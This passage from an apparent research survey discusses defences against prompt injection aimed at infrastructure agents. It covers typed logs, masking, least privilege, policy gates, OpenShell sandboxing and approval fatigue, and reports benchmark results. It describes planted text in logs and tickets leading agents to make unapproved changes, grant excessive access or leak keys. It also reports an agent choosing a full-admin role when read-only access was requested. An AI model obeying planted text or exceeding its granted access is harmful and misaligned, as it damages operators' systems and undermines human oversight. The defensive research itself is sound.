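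An agent would normally work from the typed records and could request the stored text if it needed more detail. The software would check that nobody had changed the text, then deliver it inside markers that label it as untrusted.

He and Yu tested the design with 50 planted texts in request headers and error traces. The table shows how many succeeded with each kind of telemetry. The last row adds a gateway, a program that tracks how services depend on one another and gives the agent only the relevant part of the system.

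| Telemetry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text logs | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| JSON in the OpenTelemetry format, a common standard | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Typed records | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Typed records through the gateway | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

JSON alone reduced successful attacks only modestly. Separating the text reduced them much more, mainly because the agents seldom opened it. In each of the two typed designs, the Claude agent opened the stored text in only two of 50 trials. It resisted the planted text both times, but two trials are far too few to test the markers. He and Yu acknowledge that the markers offer no guarantee once an agent opens the text.

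The success rates on ordinary logs are surprisingly high, since stock commands never worked on GPT-4o in Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Some of the difference may arise because an attack in He and Yu's test could succeed just by making the agent declare an incident over, while Pasquini and colleagues counted only harmful repairs.

Diagnosis improved when He and Yu removed the free text. They tested the agents on 120 deliberately created faults and scored them from 0 to 1, with penalties for missed faults and false findings. Claude's score rose from 0.867 with JSON to 0.902 with typed records and 0.953 with the gateway. The typed records also reduced the text Claude processed per incident by about two thirds, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter input. The gateway's information about dependencies would also help whether or not anyone had planted text.

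These results are stronger evidence than AIOpsShield's 12 tasks that an agent can often diagnose faults without free text. The faults included crashes, memory leaks, network delays and faulty releases. But He and Yu do not report separate results for faults caused by malformed input, so the "undefined" example remains a problem unless the agent opens the stored text.

The design also requires developers to use typed records in their own programs. An operator who runs other companies' software often cannot make this change, but AIOpsShield works with the logs a program already produces.

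### Masking a value and restoring it in the answer

Orca Security suggests a simpler form of replacement after its test with EC2 tags. Before the model reads the data, software masks free text that a user could have written, then restores the original text in the model's answer. If an engineer asks who owns a server, the model can reply that the owner is "masked value 1", and the software can replace that with the contents of the owner tag. For fields with a strict format, Orca also suggests checking values against a pattern. Orca reports no measurements of either method.

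Masking works well when the model only has to pass a value on, as in Willison's dual-model pattern, but less well when the answer depends on what the value means. If the model receives only "masked value 1" for an owner tag, it cannot determine whether the tag contains a person's name, a team's name or a note that the server is due for deletion.

Restoring the value also shows the engineer the attacker's words, inside an answer from a tool they trust. A malicious link in a tag cannot influence a model that never reads it, but the engineer might still click it. The interface should therefore show restored text as a quotation from the tag and not make its links clickable, as Google decided for Gemini Cloud Assist's log summaries.

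### Why commit messages and issue text are harder

An agent can't sort bug reports if software replaces each title and description with a placeholder. Replacing commit messages causes a similar problem, because engineers usually read them to learn why somebody made a change, and the message may be the only field that records the reason. Jacob and colleagues' agent became worse at fixing bugs when it lost such explanations, and Mikhalev left messages from failed tests unfiltered because of the same concern.

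A more selective approach is to remove only the sentences that seem planted. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents SONAR, a method that deletes suspected instructions from outside text before the model reads it and tries to keep everything relevant to the task. This could preserve most of a bug report, but the planted sentences are hard to identify. Input scanners missed nearly all the planted commands in *LogJack*, and a false diagnosis in a bug report is even harder to spot because honest users also suggest causes and repairs.

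Summarising the report with another model does not solve the problem either. A summary is still free text, so it can carry a false claim to the agent that has tools, as happened when Sentry's assistant repeated an attacker's fix as its own finding. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, summarising was also the riskiest of the three tasks under every defence. A quarantined reader that returns only fixed values avoids this but loses the detail that made the text useful.

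A project can more safely remove text that GitHub hides from human readers, so that the agent and a human reviewer see the same words. But Nakibly and Babo found that some projects coordinate their own agents through hidden notes, which this would also remove. Such a project could use the author GitHub records for each comment to keep notes from its own accounts and remove all other hidden text.

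Ordinary software should check who wrote a comment before the model reads it. Choi and colleagues showed that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could all mistake text in an outsider's comment for a message from a project maintainer, so telling a model to trust only maintainers is not a reliable check. Removing hidden text would not remove visible planted text, such as the issue title in Khan's test.

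## Limiting and checking the agent's actions

Planted text may still mislead an agent despite the defences its operator has put in front of the model. The operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do and by checking each action before it takes effect. Podala Narasimha designs each of the proposed Kubernetes controls on the assumption that an attacker already chooses the agent's tool calls.

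### The same false belief with different permissions

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Suppose an agent is investigating failed backups, and an outsider has planted text in a log to blame the failures on a certain account's missing permissions. The agent accepts this explanation and decides to give the account full access to the company's storage.

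If the agent has read-only access, the cloud service rejects the change. The agent may still recommend it in a report, and an engineer may follow the advice. If the agent can change access policies, the account gets full access and keeps it after the agent's session ends. The agent can often grant itself other permissions, so it may be able to bypass the operator's remaining limits.

By default, Podala Narasimha's design lets agents only fetch, list and watch Kubernetes objects. It never lets them read stored secrets, run commands inside containers, create identity tokens or edit access rules, because an agent could use any of these to gain wider access directly.

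Agents can also overreach without being attacked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked the assignment. Denying Claude permission to assign that role would also have prevented it.

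Read-only access does not prevent leaks if the agent has any way to send data out, as with Ask Gordon in Docker Desktop. Podala Narasimha cites Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate externally or change something. An agent that reads both server logs and private configuration has the first two, so its operator has to restrict the third.

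The design therefore blocks all of the agent's outgoing connections except to the model's provider, a gateway that handles tool calls, and the service that looks up internet addresses. Passwords and keys stay with the tools and never enter the model's context. Data can still leak, because the provider receives whatever the model reads and the agent's answer can contain a harmful link.

These limits take work to maintain, and a read-only agent cannot repair anything. Hostname filtering can also require extra software. According to Podala Narasimha, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service did not include hostname filtering as of late 2026, while Microsoft's and Google's did.

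### NetInjectBench

Many operators want agents that can make changes. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested whether a check at the moment of action can stop harmful changes without also stopping legitimate ones. The benchmark, published in July, has 130 invented scenarios from network operations:

- 40 ordinary tasks, such as investigating lost data packets or a failed login
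- 40 weak attacks, in which a record openly orders the agent to ignore policy or skip approval
- 40 strong attacks, in which a record falsely claims a manager's approval, an emergency, a new procedure or a vendor's authority
- 10 legitimate changes that the operator has already approved

The planted text was in tickets, alerts, logs, procedure manuals and chat messages. In each scenario, a model read one record and proposed one call to one of six simulated tools. These tools read performance data, fetched logs, searched manuals, showed the network's layout, opened a ticket or applied a configuration change. An unsafe action was usually a configuration change without approval, and sometimes a request for the network's layout.

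The researchers compared six defences with no defence on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three defences changed only the prompt, by adding safety instructions, repeating them after the record (Self-Reminder), or putting markers around the record (spotlighting). In the fourth, the same model judged the proposed call a second time without seeing the record. The last two were ordinary software: one banned all configuration changes, and the other, a policy gate, compared each proposed change with a trusted approval record.

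| Defence | Unsafe actions, weak attacks | Unsafe actions, strong attacks | Unsafe actions, all attacks | Useful actions during attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 16.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 72.7% | 30 of 30 |
| Self-Reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 77.5% | Not tested |
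| Second judgement by the model | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 30 of 30 |

False claims of authority worked much better than explicit commands against every defence that relied on a model's judgement. With spotlighting, Qwen still took an unsafe action in 48.8% of attacks and Llama in 1.3%, so an operator can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

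The ban let through 12 unsafe actions, all requests for the network's layout, and it blocked every legitimate change. On the 120 runs of ordinary tasks, 98.3% of actions were useful with the policy gate, slightly more than the undefended agent's 96.7%.

### Checking a change against a trusted record

The policy gate treats the model's tool call as a proposal:

1. The model proposes a configuration change for a particular device.
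2. The gate checks that the call has the required arguments and looks up the corresponding change record.
3. It confirms that the record has an identifier and an approved status, that the approval covers this tool, this device and this exact patch, and that the current time is within the approved maintenance window.
4. If everything matches, the gate runs the change. If anything is missing or different, it runs a safer action instead, preferably fetching logs.

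Planted text in a ticket may cause the model to treat the change as approved by a manager. This has no effect on the gate's decision, because the gate never reads the ticket's text. Shayoni and colleagues also tested the gate on 10 valid approvals and 90 with one or two errors, such as the wrong device or an expired window, and it decided all 100 correctly.

The separation fails if outsiders' text can reach the approval record, because an attacker could then write the approval as well as the request. This could happen if the company stored approvals in ticket comments, if a program copied ticket text into the approval fields, or if the agent could edit the record. Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change the record, and they did not test what happens if the record is wrong or out of date.

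The zero in the table follows largely from this assumption. None of the attacks had a valid approval, so a correctly written gate would have stopped the unapproved changes whichever model proposed them. The gate also allowed the approved changes, which is more informative, although only ten scenarios included them. The paper says that the gate also controls requests for the network's layout, but does not state the rule.

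The 99.2% rate for useful actions shows that the agent could continue its work, but not that it solved the problem. The undefended models chose a useful action in 40 of the 240 attacks, and the gate replaced 198 unsafe actions. These add up to the 238 useful actions, so every replacement must have counted as useful, even though most of them probably only fetched logs.

The main drawback is that somebody has to approve each change in advance. This suits planned maintenance, but during a sudden failure at night there may be no approved repair, and in that case the agent can only gather evidence or open a ticket. The gate also does not check whether an approved change is wise, so a change based on a false diagnosis will pass every check if the approver believes the diagnosis.

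### Rules that sort actions by risk

Advance approval for every action would be too slow, so action policies usually depend on the possible harm. Podala Narasimha proposes the following rules, where staging is a rehearsal copy of the live system:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges any proposal |
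| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Requires approval |
| Delete | Requires approval | Requires approval | Refused |

A policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies rules to an agent's tool calls, has to inspect a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A tool that sets how many copies of a program run is useful during busy periods, but setting the number to zero shuts the program down. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could see, but none of which checked the values in each call by default.

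In Podala Narasimha's untested design, a gateway checks each call and Kubernetes then checks the resulting change. If an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway, Kubernetes can still refuse to shut down the program. The design also stops an agent after repeated failed repairs and hands the incident to a person, which would help with ordinary mistakes as well as attacks.

The checks themselves take almost no time. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, checking and recording an action took a median of 22 millionths of a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for people, and engineers also have to write the rules and keep them consistent. According to *Context Kubernetes* (2026), AWS's commercial product AgentCore Policy enforces its rules outside the agent's code but can only allow or refuse an action, with no separate channel for asking a person.

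Fixed rules work best against actions that are clearly wrong for the agent's job, and are weaker against harmful actions that look like plausible repairs. An agent misled by a false diagnosis could propose installing an older, vulnerable version of a program. These rules would let it submit the proposal automatically, leaving the reviewer as the only protection.

InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends extending an agent's autonomy in four phases, starting with shadow mode, in which an agent typically makes suggestions but changes nothing. This can reveal ordinary mistakes before they cause harm. However, a good record in shadow mode is weak evidence of how the agent will respond to an attack that did not occur during the trial.

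### OpenShell and isolated execution

An isolated execution environment limits what an agent can reach from the machine it runs on. OpenShell is an open-source example that NVIDIA contributed and Red Hat helps develop. It restricts an agent's access to files, network connections, system privileges and credentials. The file and privilege limits are fixed when the environment starts, but operators can change the network rules and credentials later.

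OpenShell denies every outgoing connection unless a policy lists both the destination and the program making it. The agent also receives placeholders instead of real keys. Software outside the agent's environment replaces a placeholder with the real key only when the request is going to an approved destination. Because the agent never holds the real keys, it can't paste them into a public comment, which the GitHub agents did in Guan's demonstrations.

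Some of OpenShell's defaults are less strict than this suggests. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell allows any kind of request to an approved web destination unless the operator adds further rules. If the operator does add rules, for example to allow only reading, OpenShell logs violations but doesn't block them until the operator turns on enforcement. NVIDIA also warns that each approved destination could be used to leak data.

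An isolated infrastructure agent still needs narrow permissions on the systems it manages. Isolation protects the machine and limits where data can go, but it does not make an authorised change safe. If the policy lets an agent reach a cloud service and the agent's credentials allow it to delete a database there, OpenShell may forward the deletion as a permitted request.

The drawbacks are mostly setup work and lost flexibility. LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged in October that the expense and management effort looked significant. In November, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, its label for experimental software that few organisations have tested in production.

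When OpenShell blocks an unlisted destination, it prompts an operator to decide whether to allow access. An approval remains in force until someone destroys the environment, so one hurried decision can have a lasting effect. In *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell*, Stevens (2026) reports that a policy advisor also asks the agent to justify blocked actions in plain language. The justification may help an operator understand an honest request, but if the agent has been misled, its justification will reflect the false information.

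### Approval fatigue

Human confirmation can stop an action that no fixed rule anticipated, but only if the person examines the request. Docker's confirmation fix for Ask Gordon depends on this, as do similar prompts in other tools, and that is their weakness.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most requests were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a study the company paid for, one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 professional testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

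The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live system. Anthropic also used the study to promote an automatic alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline over a session.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. A tool therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as proof that its user trusts the agent.

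Asking users for approval less often may help. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make.

An approval must also apply to one specific action. Podala Narasimha ties it to the exact tool and arguments and makes it expire. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds that an agent can use a single approval several times when it retries a task or recovers from a crash. The software should therefore count each use in a store that the agent cannot modify.

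### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Approval fatigue is a serious objection to human review. If people approve plausible requests, an attacker only has to make the agent produce one, and the agent can add true details that make a false diagnosis more convincing. The best reply is that reviewers can verify the request itself instead of relying on the agent's explanation, which may be based on information the attacker supplied.

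In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when reviewers get independent evidence. Hossain and Shayoni also worked on NetInjectBench. The team asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions about office tasks. In one example, a user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads the agent to put raw invoice data in the file. The final request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

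Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed a history of events, which came from a trusted recorder, not from the agent's account of its work.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
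| The user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Linking the evidence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. The best interface would take roughly 55 minutes for 100 decisions, compared with 27 for the short description. Reviewers still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

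Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. Attacks on a real system would be much rarer, and the 13.6% in Anthropic's study may be closer to how people react to one dangerous request among many ordinary ones. The independent evidence can also be incomplete. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and reviewers would get no warning of the rest.

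Software can also verify requests without relying on the agent's reasons. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent state its claims in fixed fields, including the resource, the expected effect and any untrusted text it used. A server compares these claims with its own records, refuses the action if they contradict the records, and sends uncertain cases to a person. An explanation cannot give the agent new permissions. The system stopped all 96 clear contradictions in a test, but the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows its specification.

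*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a second model to decide whether to approve the agent's actions. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a log doesn't reach it directly. In early tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The check adds little delay to most actions, but the missed cases matter on a production system.

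A later test that Anthropic commissioned found no successful injections in 720 attempts against any of three recent Claude models with this check. However, without the check, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence of what the check adds. Willison (2026) finds the approach better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

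None of these checks fully deals with a false diagnosis. If an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing service, a harmful repair can fit the request, use only permitted tools and target the correct device. The reviewer has to test the supposed cause against evidence that an outsider could not have written. If the agent blames a recent update, for example, the reviewer can check the deployment record to see whether the update happened and whether the errors began afterwards. It would also help to tell the reviewer that the diagnosis came from a field that any website visitor could fill in.

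Evidence helps only if the reviewer uses it. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of tools for checking web agents, evidence pages made verification more efficient. Some participants used the pages to investigate independently, but others only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted its answer without examining whether those steps were correct. *HANSEL* suggests marking uncertain claims or requiring people to inspect particular evidence before accepting a result, which would add some delay to each approval.
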